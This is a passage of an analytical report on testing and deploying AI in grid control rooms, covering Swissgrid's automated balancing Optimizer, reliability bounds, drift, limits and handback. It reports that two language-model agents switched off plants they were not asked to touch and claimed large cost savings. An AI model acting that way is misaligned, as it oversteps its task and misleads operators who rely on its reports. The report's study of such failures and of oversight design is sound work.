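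The guarantee is still valuable because it shows the grid operator where the evidence ends. The system can stop proposing dispatches when demand passes 100 percent, which is also the level where the heavy-load tests suggest problems begin.

### Switching agents and wrong forecasts

Reinforcement learning for switching developed largely through Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions started by the French grid operator RTE. Entrants' agents had to keep a simulated grid running through changing demand and simulated attacks. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* describes the winner of the 2022 round, which used a grid with 118 substations. The winning agent combined learned switching with a redispatch optimiser and reached a survival rate of 82 percent, compared with 75 percent for redispatch alone. It also reduced redispatch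 costs by 60 percent. The comparison is useful because a control room would otherwise use redispatch, but a survival rate of 82 percent would be far too low for a real grid.

The developers later tested the agent on 246 simulated days with congestion and no attacks. Redispatch alone left 0.68 percent of the overload, switching alone left 5.2 percent, and combinations of the two left 0.37 to 0.48 percent. This suggests that an agent limited to switching needs another remedy as a backup.

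The developers' most useful test for a control room measured how switching plans perform when the wind forecast is wrong. They took plans made for one forecast and applied them to days when wind output was 10 percent higher or lower everywhere, or 25 percent higher in one half of the grid and 25 percent lower in the other. More than 75 percent of the actions still did better than doing nothing, but a small share did much worse, with overloads that the developers call potentially disastrous. Reporting only the average improvement would have hidden these cases. A grid operator can find them beforehand by testing each plan against several forecasts, and can then discard plans that fail badly on any of them.

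Judging by NESO's survey of switching tools, success in the competitions has not yet led to much live use.

### Language-model agents on grid tasks

Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, gave four language models three tasks each on a 200-bus grid. The models chose which simulations to run, and ordinary grid software did the calculations. One task was to find the most critical single-line outages. All four models identified the outage that would raise costs most, by 21.6 percent. Two other outages were much more serious because they left the grid with no workable dispatch. Three models found only one of these, and the fourth found neither. The grid has only 246 lines and transformers, so ordinary software could have tested every one.

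In another task, four models had to reduce cost by adjusting the plants' output on a grid already at its cheapest dispatch. Two correctly reported no improvement. The other two switched plants off, which they had not been asked to do, and reported savings of 35 and 37 percent. A score based on cost would have ranked those two first.

Longer tasks give agents more opportunities to make errors. *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow* (2026) describes agents that simulated how a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid responds to faults. The researchers list ten errors. The agents' own checks caught two, an agent reported one, and a review of an agent's report found another. The researchers caught the other six while supervising. In one case, a shortcut in the calculation produced a false collapse of the grid. The list can't include errors that nobody noticed, and the researchers sent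 the agents 63 messages as they worked, so these results don't show how the agents would perform alone.

Newer models may do better, but a higher average score doesn't show how consistently they succeed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four similar versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. A stricter score counted a group only if the model answered all four versions correctly on each of four tries. The five models averaged 85.8 percent on that score.

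| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have gotten all 16 answers right only about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). The actual rate is higher because its errors cluster on a few questions. For the same reason, asking it again seldom helps. Counting a question as correct if any of four tries is right raises its score only from 97.8 to 97.9 percent.

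These percentages don't predict error rates in a control room, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, and most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. But the method carries over well. Engineers can ask an assistant about the same overload several times, rename the substation, reorder the table or move the fault by an hour, and count the task as passed only if every answer is right.

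### Forecasts in extreme weather

A forecast's average error over a year can fall even as its errors on the worst days grow. Suppose a demand forecast is off by 1 percent on 360 ordinary days and by 10 percent on five storm days, for an average error of 1.12 percent. A new model is off by 0.9 percent on the ordinary days and 15 percent on the storm days, for an average of 1.09 percent. In an area with 600 MW of demand, the new model's forecast would be off by 90 MW in a storm, compared with 60 MW for the old one.

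This problem is more severe for wind power. Many turbines shut down to prevent damage at wind speeds of around 25 metres per second. If the forecast is 24 and the wind reaches 26, an error of only 8 percent, a wind farm expected to run at full output may produce nothing.

Grid operators should score storms, heat waves and cold spells separately, and look at the largest errors one by one. A yearly average would barely show, for example, whether ERCOT's extra neural network for extreme weather helps. Even three years may contain only 15 days of such weather, which is too few for a reliable average but enough to reveal an obvious failure. Operators should also score the existing forecast on the same days, since every method does worse in a storm.

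### How many failure-free trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time, independently. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, the Greek control-room study, the safety rules held in all 1,416 runs. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/1,416, or 0.21 percent. A dispatch system that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 a year, so with the same record it could still break its safety rules up to about 220 times a year. This bound covers only the safety rules. The four models completed between 89.8 and 94.1 percent of their tasks.

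To support a claim of fewer than one failure a year, a grid operator needs about 315,000 trials without a failure, which is three years of five-minute decisions. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the requirement rises to nearly five years. Replaying three archived years is much faster than shadow running for three years, but the results are subject to the limits of replay.

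The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but grid conditions rarely are. If a system misjudges a heat wave at 14:00, it will probably misjudge it again at 14:05. The 1,416 runs in the Greek study repeated only 118 different tasks, and the study warns that such repetitions are not independent samples of live operation. The table shows how much the result depends on what counts as one trial.

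| Evidence without a failure | Independent trials | Upper bound | Failures still possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek study, counting runs | 1,416 | 0.21% | About 220 |
| Greek study, counting tasks | 118 | 2.5% | About 2,700 |
| Three years, counting decisions | 315,360 | 0.00095% | 1 |
| Three years, counting days | 1,095 | 0.27% of days | One whole day, or 288 decisions |

The correct figure probably lies between those given by the two ways of counting. By the same formula, the 100 successful repairs that Bhan and colleagues report for each grid support only the claim that repairs fail less than 3 percent of the time.

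Rare events weaken the evidence further. If a certain kind of storm has a 10 percent chance of occurring in any year, there is a 73 percent chance that three years of testing will not include one (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The system could fail in every such storm and still finish the test with a perfect record. Simulated storms can fill the gap only to the extent that the simulator models them accurately. Engineers should report storm results separately, because failures in storms would barely change an average taken over a million easy cases.

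### How an independent check changes the numbers

An independent security check reduces the amount of testing the AI needs. A failure reaches the grid only if the AI proposes an insecure action and the check misses it:

failures a year = decisions × share insecure × share the check misses

Suppose engineers feed 300 known insecure proposals to the check and it rejects them all. By the same rule, the check misses at most 1 percent, which reduces the 220 possible failures to about two. Keeping failures below one a year then takes about 3,150 failure-free trials of the AI instead of 315,000. The bounds on the AI and the check hold together with at least 90 percent confidence. It therefore makes sense to spend much of the test budget on the check, which is usually simpler than the AI and changes less often.

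The saving depends on the check catching the errors that the AI makes. If a tenth of the insecure proposals come from a wrong line rating in a grid model that the AI and the check share, the check will miss all of them. If it also misses 1 percent of the others, about 24 failures a year remain possible. The 300 planted proposals would not reveal this problem if engineers had used the same wrong rating to decide which proposals were insecure. The test therefore needs some cases based on field measurements or a separately maintained model.

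A second language model may not be a good check on the first, because both can make the same mistakes. In one group of questions about spatial arrangement, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, although the models came from three competing companies. A power-flow calculation is less likely to share a language model's mistakes.

Whenever the check rejects a proposal, dispatchers or a classical solver have to supply a replacement. If it rejects 5 percent of 288 proposals a day, they have to supply about 14, and most of these may fall in the same difficult hour. The tests should count rejections as well as insecure actions.

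### Watching for drift

Test results lose their value as the grid changes. New solar parks, batteries and lines can make the training data a poorer match for present conditions, a process called drift. The AI system can also change. Google retired one of the models that Kelly and colleagues had used to build their questions, and redirected requests for it to a newer version before the final tests began. If a grid operator uses a model hosted by an outside company, that company could replace the tested assistant in the same way. The operator can avoid this by running a fixed copy on its own computers, as the Greek researchers did.

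Drift shows up fairly quickly in common errors. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations a day and the security check normally rejects 1 percent. That is about 30 rejections in 30 days, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 46. If the rate doubles, about 60 rejections are expected, so an alarm set at 46 would very probably go off in the first month. But if a serious failure goes from happening once in ten years to once in five, counting failures would not reveal the change in time to be useful.

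Grid operators therefore have to watch for earlier signs, such as how much the repair changes each dispatch or how often demand leaves the range in the training data. They also need to compare the AI's forecast errors with those of a simple method, such as reusing the value from the same hour of the previous week. If both methods get worse, the weather may have been difficult, but drift is more likely if only the AI does.

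Once dispatchers have seen the AI's advice, their decisions are a less reliable check on it, because agreement may only mean that they followed it. On a sample of days, a grid operator can have dispatchers record their own choice before the advice appears.

Al-Refai and colleagues recommend defining the conditions a system is meant for, detecting when it leaves them and switching to a safe alternative, an approach from safety engineering. For a dispatch system, these conditions might include a range of demand, a list of grid layouts and a maximum age for the measurements. Software can check all three before each proposal. Some dangerous situations will still pass these checks, because a combination of individually ordinary values can be new to the system.

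After a software update or a major change to the grid, engineers should repeat the replay and the simulated faults, and usually a period of shadow running. A permanent collection of difficult cases makes this quicker, particularly if it includes every failure found so far. Developers should keep some of these cases out of training, or the system may learn the answers without getting better at similar problems.

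## Deciding when the system may act without approval

Even after a system has passed its tests, a grid operator can require a dispatcher to approve every action. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, dropped that requirement in 2025 for most of its purchases of balancing energy. Its job advert *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026) describes the company as the first European grid operator to run such a system. Swissgrid's experience is the best available test of the arguments for and against automatic mode, though much of the record isn't public.

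### The decision that Swissgrid automated

When Swiss electricity production and consumption differ, Swissgrid relies mainly on its automatic and manual frequency restoration reserves (aFRR and mFRR). It has to order mFRR in advance, in 15-minute blocks. According to Swissgrid's project web page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, mFRR is usually cheaper, and using it first keeps aFRR free for critical situations. Loser (2026) describes the decision in *Active Balancing Meeting* as how much mFRR to buy, with aFRR automatically covering the rest.

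Suppose Switzerland is forecast to be 200 MW short for the next quarter-hour, and take invented prices of €100 per megawatt-hour for mFRR and €200 for aFRR. Ordering 200 MW of mFRR costs €5,000, while leaving the whole shortage to aFRR costs €10,000. But if the shortage turns out to be only 120 MW, aFRR has to offset the extra 80 MW by reducing production, and Swiss plants now often charge for this. At €50 per megawatt-hour, the charge adds €1,000, for a total of €6,000. Ordering exactly 120 MW of mFRR would have cost €3,000.

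Because the need is uncertain, the cheapest order is the one for which

chance of ordering too much = (aFRR price − mFRR price) / (aFRR price + price of reducing production)

With these prices, the result is 100/250, or 40 percent. At that point, the last megawatt-hour of mFRR costs €100 and saves a net €100 on average, because it has a 60 percent chance of saving €200 of aFRR and a 40 percent chance of adding €50 of cost.

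Swissgrid's Optimizer software uses a trained model to forecast the imbalance up to two hours ahead. An optimisation program then chooses the order. The Optimizer sets the amount itself, whereas Europe's automatic balancing platforms work from an amount a grid operator has requested.

### From a tool hardly anyone used to automatic mode

The control room began using the Optimizer in advisory mode in May 2024. Swissgrid's slide deck *BGM Partner Meeting 2024* (2024) records a "shaky go-live".

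| 2024 | Time the tool was working | Forecast compared with what dispatchers activated | Use in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 27% | 14% better | 1% |
| July | 88% | 14% better | about 1% |
| August | 90% | 29% better | 15% |
| November | 95% | 38% better | 25% |

In July the tool was working most of the time, but dispatchers still ignored nearly all of its advice, so reliability alone did not persuade them to use it. Each calculation took up to three minutes, which left dispatchers ten minutes to evaluate the result. If they had used all ten minutes in each of the day's 96 quarter-hours, they would have spent 16 hours evaluating results.

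They were also sceptical. Steiner's company blog post, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, quotes them asking, "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to help, which increased use of the tool. The teams then decided at a joint meeting to try full automation, which they put into operation between January and May 2025.

By November 2025 the Optimizer was carrying out 96 percent of balancing energy activations, according to Swissgrid. Its imbalance forecast was off by an average of 51 MW, compared with 81 MW for dispatchers. That comparison may be a little unfair to the dispatchers, because in 2024 Swissgrid compared the forecasts with the amounts dispatchers had activated, and a dispatcher who expects a shortage of 200 MW may sensibly order less.

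The advisory year produced good evidence about the forecasts, because engineers could score them whether or not anyone followed them. There is much less evidence about how dispatchers and the Optimizer work together, because even in November dispatchers used only a quarter of its advice.

### What Swissgrid has and hasn't disclosed

The Optimizer activates balancing energy automatically "up to a certain threshold", according to Swissgrid's results announcement for 2025. Swissgrid does not appear to have published the threshold in megawatts. According to the 2024 slides, 90 percent of the balancing need was below 250 MW, which they compare to autopilots flying 90 percent of a commercial flight. This suggests that the system handles routine needs and people handle the peaks, but 250 MW would only be a guess at the threshold.

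There also seems to be no public description of how a dispatcher stops the Optimizer, how long that takes or what happens to orders already placed, and there is no public list of its errors. Swissgrid probably keeps one internally, because its *Annual Report 2025* mentions a general system for reporting and investigating events. The report also describes the Optimizer as "making recommendations", which was true only until the spring, when the approval step was removed.

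Swissgrid credits the Optimizer with saving about €20 million in 2025, roughly a tenth of what it paid for balancing energy that year, but hasn't explained the calculation. The slides from November 2025 project a saving of €58 million a year, with annual costs of €256 million with dispatchers and €198 million with the Optimizer. At that rate, eight months would save about €39 million, nearly twice the €20 million.

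A simple comparison with the previous year would not settle the matter, because several other things changed. Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland* attributes part of the drop in extreme events in 2025 to better solar forecasts. There was also a price cap on mandatory aFRR offers, according to the consultancy Neon. In January 2026 Swissgrid then changed the price that companies pay for their imbalances, and its monthly spending on balancing energy fell by €10 to 20 million compared with a year earlier. In a good month, that drop was as large as the Optimizer's reported saving for all of 2025. (The regulator notes in Egli (2026), in *Meeting BGM Expertengruppe 2026*, that costs in January were already close to those of the previous December, and that the figures leave out payments to companies that help with balancing.)

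A better method would be to have dispatchers decide alone on randomly chosen days and compare the costs on those days with the costs on automatic days. The weather and market rules would then affect both groups about equally. If such a trial seems too expensive, dispatchers could write down what they would have ordered for a sample of quarter-hours, and analysts could later calculate what those orders would have cost.

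### The case for automatic action

The usual argument for automation, speed, is fairly weak here because a dispatcher who buys mFRR every quarter-hour has time to approve each purchase. But automatic mode removes the ten minutes of evaluation, and the Optimizer can use that time to wait for newer data.

Consistency is a stronger argument for letting the system act without approval. Swissgrid found that its dispatchers already predicted the peaks accurately, and that the gains came from many small, laborious decisions. The €20 million gain, spread over the roughly 23,500 quarter-hours from May to December, comes to about €850 each. That is worth having every time, but a dispatcher dealing with an overloaded line will reasonably leave it for later, while software can do both at once.

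The reduction in workload is plausible for the same reason, although Swissgrid has published no measurements of it. The most persuasive evidence is that three quarters of the advisory tool's recommendations had no effect, even after six months of improvements. The realistic alternative to automatic mode was therefore a good forecast that dispatchers mostly didn't use.

Swissgrid could have tried approval mode as an intermediate step, with dispatchers pressing a button to confirm each order. This would have saved some typing, but they would still have had to read 96 proposals a day. Without time to do so, they would probably have confirmed most of them out of habit.

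### The case for keeping approval

Requiring approval keeps a named person responsible for each decision. This matters because the people who pay for a bad purchase of balancing energy have no part in making it. Swissgrid bills the companies whose imbalances made the energy necessary, and consumers ultimately bear the cost, according to *Prüfung von Wirtschaftlichkeitsaspekten bei der netzseitigen Versorgungssicherheit* (2025) by the Swiss federal audit office (EFK).

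A dispatcher who confirms an order without time to read it is only formally responsible for it. It would be fairer to hold a named manager responsible for the limits within which the system acts and for approving each new version of the software. Versions change often. In a job advert, Swissgrid promises short release cycles on the live system and seeks engineers who enjoy "vibe coding", a loose style of programming with AI, but accept that the final details must be "rock solid". The engineers must track the gains and losses their own module causes, which is useful accountability but comes after the event.

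Unusual conditions, such as those created by the price reform of January 2026, are the best argument for requiring approval. Swiss power companies and traders belong to balance groups, each expected to feed as much power into the grid as it takes out. The new price rewards groups whose deviations help balance the country as a whole. Traders now react to the same shortages as the Optimizer, so the combined response can be too large. If the Optimizer orders 200 MW for an expected shortage of 200 MW and traders supply another 120 MW, the country has a surplus of 120 MW.

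In November 2025, Swissgrid's data scientists warned that a model trained on two years of history could not anticipate how companies would react to the new price. Large imbalances became rare, with 13 quarter-hours above 500 MW by 7 June 2026, compared with 531 in all of 2025. But the remaining imbalances were harder to predict. They changed direction 23.5 times a day instead of 19.7, and the correlation between consecutive values fell from 0.85 to 0.72. Loser reports that traders' positions cause unpredictable imbalances of more than 150 MW every week, and can make a bad situation worse, even using up all of the aFRR.

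Swissgrid adapted the Optimizer so that software now selects the most accurate forecasting model automatically, models can specialise in recent data, and the optimisation accounts for the risk of having to correct an order later. The changes make sense, but automatic selection means that the forecasting model in use can change without anyone deciding to change it.

Requiring a dispatcher's approval would probably not have helped much with the traders, because the dispatcher would have seen the same incomplete data. Companies were reporting some trades late or not at all, which distorted the Optimizer's estimate of the balance. Since 23 June 2026, Swissgrid has used the power exchange's records when the reports disagree with them. For the first months of a new market rule, a lower cap on what the system may buy would be better protection than requiring approval.

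The last objection to automatic mode is that people supervise less carefully when little goes wrong, because automation bias can affect those who watch a system as well as those who approve its proposals. Swissgrid's dispatchers regularly check the results, according to Steiner, but the company hasn't published how often they intervene or how many errors they catch, so it is unclear whether their supervision has weakened.

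Automatic mode seems justified for small, routine purchases, where a single error causes modest losses and people lacked the time to do better. It is harder to justify for large purchases, because dispatchers were already good at predicting the peaks and an error can use up the emergency reserve.

### Limits on what the system may do

A grid operator can set limits that keep the system within this routine range. The settings below are invented for an area about the size of Switzerland.

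| Limit | Illustrative setting | Problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | At most 250 MW of mFRR at a time | A badly wrong forecast |
| Rate of change | At most 100 MW up or down per quarter-hour | A jump caused by faulty data |
| Reversals | At most two changes of direction an hour | Overshooting with the traders |
| Permitted actions | Ordering mFRR on the national market, nothing else | An action nobody has tested |
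| Automatic handback | When the data are too old, or the forecast need exceeds the volume limit | Acting on an outdated picture, or beyond the tested range |

The volume limit lets operators calculate how much the worst single error would cost. If the system orders 250 MW of unneeded power at an extreme price of €1,000 per megawatt-hour, the quarter-hour costs €62,500, plus a similar amount if cancelling the power is just as expensive. An operator can decide whether that is acceptable without understanding the forecasting model. But the limits also slow correct responses. If a plant failure suddenly leaves the area 300 MW short, a system that may add only 100 MW per quarter-hour cannot replace the plant by itself, so dispatchers have to handle such events.

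Separate, simple software should enforce the limits, because an update to the AI could otherwise change them by accident. Each new version of the AI could also start with a lower volume limit, which the operator raises as evidence accumulates.

The stop function should work even when the Optimizer's own computer has frozen. A stop button that sends a request to that computer could fail in that case, so the software that receives the orders should be able to refuse them. Engineers should test the stop on the live system during quiet hours and measure how long it takes. They should also know which orders it doesn't affect, because a plant that has begun to deliver a quarter-hour of mFRR may have to complete it.

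The grid must still be balanced after the system stops. A sensible default is to leave existing mFRR orders in place, order nothing new, and let aFRR cover the difference while a dispatcher takes over. Swissgrid already uses a similar default in its classical automatic control. If the controller cannot read the current list of aFRR offers, it uses a backup list based on an earlier auction. This keeps the grid balanced, but it can activate expensive offers before cheap ones and adds risk if the grid is already in a critical state.

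The backup list was in use for almost 16 hours in its first six months on the European platform. Swissgrid then added duplicate data channels, automatic retries and a way for dispatchers to upload the list by hand, which reduced the backup's use to about two hours in the first half of 2023. But the backup was in use again from midnight to 05:45 on 13 May 2024. A default meant for a few minutes may therefore have to last for hours, and tests should cover that case too.

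### Handing back control during a disturbance

Automatic handback tends to happen when dispatchers are already busy, because the conditions that push a system past its limits also add to their work. In an invented example, an area has 300 MW of aFRR, and new mFRR orders take 15 minutes to arrive. The system is allowed to use up to 250 MW of mFRR. At 14:00 a storm starts to reduce solar output, and the shortage grows by 15 MW a minute.

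| Time | Shortage | mFRR delivered | aFRR in use | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 200 MW | 200 MW | 0 | The system orders another 50 MW, which takes it to its limit |
| 14:05 | 275 MW | 200 MW | 75 MW | The forecast exceeds the limit, and the system alerts the dispatcher |
| 14:08 | 320 MW | 200 MW | 120 MW | Last chance to order mFRR that will arrive in time |
| 14:15 | 425 MW | 250 MW | 175 MW | The 50 MW arrives, and the dispatcher orders more |
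| 14:23 | 545 MW | 250 MW | 295 MW | aFRR is almost used up |
| 14:30 | 650 MW | 250 MW, plus the new order | Falling | The dispatcher's order arrives, seven minutes late |

The time the dispatcher has to decide is

(mFRR including orders on the way + aFRR reserve − present shortage) / growth per minute − delivery time

At 14:05 this is (250 + 300 − 275)/15 − 15, or about three minutes. In that time, the dispatcher must notice the alert, perhaps while dealing with a line the same storm has tripped. The dispatcher must also find out what is running and what is on order, estimate how far the shortage will grow, and place an order. Someone who overlooks the 50 MW already on its way will order 50 MW too much. Because the system has been handling the balance all day, the dispatcher also starts out knowing less about the state of the grid than someone who had been balancing it by hand.

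From about 14:23 until the new order arrives, unplanned flows from neighbouring grids cover the shortfall, which reaches 100 MW just before 14:30.

Under this default, the system keeps its 250 MW running and the dispatcher only has to decide how much to add. If the handback had instead cancelled all mFRR at 14:05, aFRR would have had to cover the full 275 MW and would have run out in less than two minutes.

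Alerting the dispatcher earlier helps more than having the dispatcher respond faster. If the system had warned at 13:50 that the storm might push the need past its limit, the dispatcher would have had 18 minutes to order in time. The disadvantage is false alarms. A system that alerts the dispatcher as soon as the chance of passing the limit reaches 10 percent could be wrong nine times out of ten. That is acceptable if false alarms take a minute of attention each and happen a few times a month, but not if they happen several times a shift.

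To help the dispatcher decide, the alert should also show the present shortage, the power on order and its arrival times, the aFRR still available, and the latest time to act. Swissgrid has introduced dashboards and joint training for its dispatchers, though it hasn't described how they practise a handback. Trainers could run a case like this one in a simulator and time the dispatchers. If most of them need eight minutes to place a correct order, the alert has to come by 14:00, and the operator should set the handback limit accordingly.

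## How dependence builds up and what removal costs

A dispatcher who bought balancing energy by hand until last year might manage such a handback in eight minutes. Someone who joined after the switch to automatic mode could need much longer, because they have never done the job on an ordinary day. If nobody in the control room can do the system's work, the grid operator has to keep the system running even when it would prefer to turn it off.

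Lost skill is one of several causes of this dependence. Grid operators can also plan staffing, reserves and new grid connections around a system, and traders can adapt their habits to it. All of these causes raise the cost of removal, which covers what a grid operator spends and loses by withdrawing a system in use, as well as the risk during the transition.

### Dispatchers lose practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation weakens skill. It is mainly about industrial plants, but it opens with a quotation that lists electric power networks among the highly automated systems that still need people.

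Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare cases that its designers couldn't automate. Handling those cases takes skills people used to practise on the routine ones. Experienced plant staff can move a process to a new level in a few actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. After years of only watching, an experienced person may perform like a beginner. In grid balancing, that might mean ordering 100 MW too much during a storm and having to reverse it a quarter of an hour later.

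Operators' knowledge fades as well. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one, but someone who takes over because of an alarm doesn't have that time.

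Bainbridge was also concerned that the next generation of supervisors, unlike those running automated plants in 1983, would never have done the work by hand. The most successful automation rarely needs anyone to step in, so it may require the most spending on training. Bainbridge knew of a plant where staff seem to have found their own way to practise, by switching the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

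The paper is an argument with few measurements, and later evidence is still fairly thin. The most discussed field study comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a research review, reports that when experienced doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of procedures before AI assistance became routine and in 22.4 percent afterwards. But the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, only 19 doctors took part, and other measures of their performance did not fall significantly.

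The evidence from aviation is somewhat stronger. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Other research it cites found that pilots who rely on automation keep their control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Dispatchers who rely on automation may therefore lose the skills they need most, since their work is almost entirely thinking.

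Experiments with AI assistance suggest a similar pattern over shorter periods. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse after the researchers took the help away, though the reason may be that weaker solvers asked more often. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a synthesis on the use of generative AI by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Several studies in the synthesis found that people performed better with the AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, without it.

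None of this evidence comes from dispatchers. They probably lose skill too, but nobody seems to have measured how fast.

A grid operator may foresee the loss of human skill and still choose to accept it. Gan and Gan model an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for errors together. When the checker improves, human skill adds less, so the organisation gains less from practice and provides less of it. The table shows their numerical example.

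| Errors detected | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organisation starts retraining at once, so the gap after a failure shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods. In the meantime, it can raise its detection rate at the moment of failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent by accepting false alarms in 20 percent of cases instead of 5. These figures follow from chosen assumptions, not data, and the model assumes that people add something even while the checker works. But the model shows how skill can decline without anyone being careless, since its managers know exactly what they are giving up.

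### Posts and procedures disappear

Grid operators publish little about control-room staffing, so the loss of posts and procedures is mostly an inference. When software takes over a task, the people who did it move to other work, and their posts may disappear when they retire. The written procedure also becomes outdated, because nobody uses it and so nobody notices when a telephone number or a screen changes.

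A grid operator can rebuild both, but it takes time. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, training takes four periods to have any effect, and the organisation loses a tenth of its existing skill in each period. Three of these losses occur before the training takes effect, so an organisation that must never fall below 1 unit of skill has to start with about 1.37 units (1/0.9³). If its skill has already shrunk to the minimum when the system fails, training that starts then will come too late.

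### The grid uses up the room a tool creates

A tool that raises a secure limit lets the grid operator connect more consumers. In the two-area example, a switching action raised the limit from 300 to 350 MW. With plants B and C at full output, and ignoring reserves, the east can then meet 850 MW of demand instead of 800.

Suppose the grid operator relies on an AI tool to find that switching action, and connects new factories until peak demand reaches 830 MW. Before the factories were connected, losing the tool would have cost €1,500 an hour in more expensive electricity. Now, losing it at the peak would leave 30 MW of demand that the grid couldn't supply securely, even if the operator paid for more expensive electricity.

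Real grids are making more use of their existing lines, partly because of software. Statnett, the Norwegian grid operator, reports that it added 1,000 MW of capacity to its existing grid and power system in 2025 and connected 490 MW of new consumption. It says new market calculations and automated balancing allow larger flows. It is also upgrading lines to run at higher temperatures, which they could still do without the software, and it doesn't say how much of the 1,000 MW comes from the software and how much from the upgrades.

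Better forecasts can have a similar effect on reserves. Suppose a grid operator holds reserve equal to 2.5 times its typical forecast error. If AI reduces that error from 80 to 60 MW, the reserve can fall from 200 to 150 MW. If the operator then stops using the AI, it has to buy back the 50 MW, but the plant that used to supply that reserve may have closed for lack of business.

### Traders, other software and the supplier

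Power companies and traders adapt to how a system behaves. In Switzerland, traders now react to the same shortages as Swissgrid's Optimizer, so withdrawing the Optimizer could change their results as well as Swissgrid's. Other software also comes to depend on the system. For example, a program that checks tomorrow's reserves may stop working without a forecast every 15 minutes in a fixed format. Engineers may discover such links only when they switch something off.

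The supplier can also become hard to replace, though this is again an inference, since contracts for dispatch software are rarely public. Another company can often take over a classical optimisation program because the new engineers can read its equations, but a trained model has no such readable description of what it does. To maintain the model without the supplier, a grid operator needs the training data, the training software and people who know how to use them. It needs them regularly, because drift makes a model that isn't updated less accurate. Developing the system in-house, as Swissgrid does, avoids dependence on a supplier but creates dependence on a small team of engineers.

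### The Nordic switch to automated balancing

Dependence usually develops over years and out of public view. The Nordic countries are an exception because their four grid operators automated a central control-room task on a single day, 4 March 2025. The system uses classical optimisation, not AI, so it cannot show how a trained model would fail, but it is a useful test of how hard automation is to reverse.

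According to Statnett, dispatchers until that day balanced the shared Nordic grid by hand, guided by its frequency, at a 60-minute resolution. The new process balances each bidding zone (an area with a single electricity price) separately, in 15-minute steps.

The Nordic Operations Development Group's *Nordic Balancing Philosophy* (2025) describes how grid operators activate manual reserve (mFRR). Each operator forecasts how much reserve its zones will need, and power companies submit offers at least 45 minutes before each quarter-hour begins. The Nordic Libra algorithm then selects the offers that meet those needs at the greatest overall economic benefit, within the capacity of the lines between zones. The operators' systems send the orders to the power companies electronically. If a plant fails between runs of the algorithm, dispatchers can activate offers directly from a local list.

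The grid operators prepared for the launch by testing the whole process in an internal trial, which Nordic Balancing Model's *Shadow Operation of the new nordic mFRR energy activation market* (2024) presented to power companies. They also postponed the launch from December 2024 because safe implementation needed more time, according to eSett's *Postponement of Nordic mFRR Energy Activation Market (mFRR EAM) Go-Live*.

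For the launch of automated balancing, the Nordic grid operators (transmission system operators, or TSOs) raised their automatic reserve (aFRR) to 500 MW in each direction. It had been 200 to 400 MW, according to MNI's *Nordic TSOs to Increase aFRR Procurement to 500MW*. The TSOs' *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR)* (2025) explains that they added reserve because so many new procedures and IT tools put system security at risk. Changing back to manual balancing would carry similar risks and probably require extra reserve again.

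High prices were the most visible problem after the launch. *A new chapter for Nordic grid balancing* (Shinde, 2025) reports that balancing prices reached nearly €5,000 per megawatt-hour within two weeks. Statnett analysed the first year's price spikes and named limited line capacity and a shortage of moderately priced offers as the main causes. Technical problems also contributed, including times when a grid operator had to fall back on its local process.

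Norway's system operating costs were particularly high in spring 2025, then settled at a lower level in the second half of the year. Automation can't fully explain the high spring costs, because the regulator has also compensated Statnett for high costs from 2021 to 2024. But eSett's *Nordic Electricity Market* still found regular price spikes in all the Nordic countries in the first quarter of 2026.

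Some of the volatility comes from the new rules and would have occurred even with perfect software. In *15 min mFRR energiamarkkina ja vaikutukset tasevastaaville*, a presentation for the Finnish grid operator Fingrid, Joki-Pesola (2025) explains that Finland used to let its chronic surplus flow to Sweden. Now the system corrects the surplus within Finland, which takes more balancing energy, and little of the work is still manual.

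Automated balancing also depends on data links. Fingrid's *Disturbance in mFRR Energy Market Messaging* (2026) describes a fault that lasted from 19:15 on 13 March to 14:30 the next day and affected incoming offers and outgoing orders. Two weeks later, Fingrid went a whole day without the Nordic control signal for automatic reserve because of a communication failure, according to its *Exceptional Nordic activation in the aFRR energy market* (2026). Neither notice mentions power cuts.

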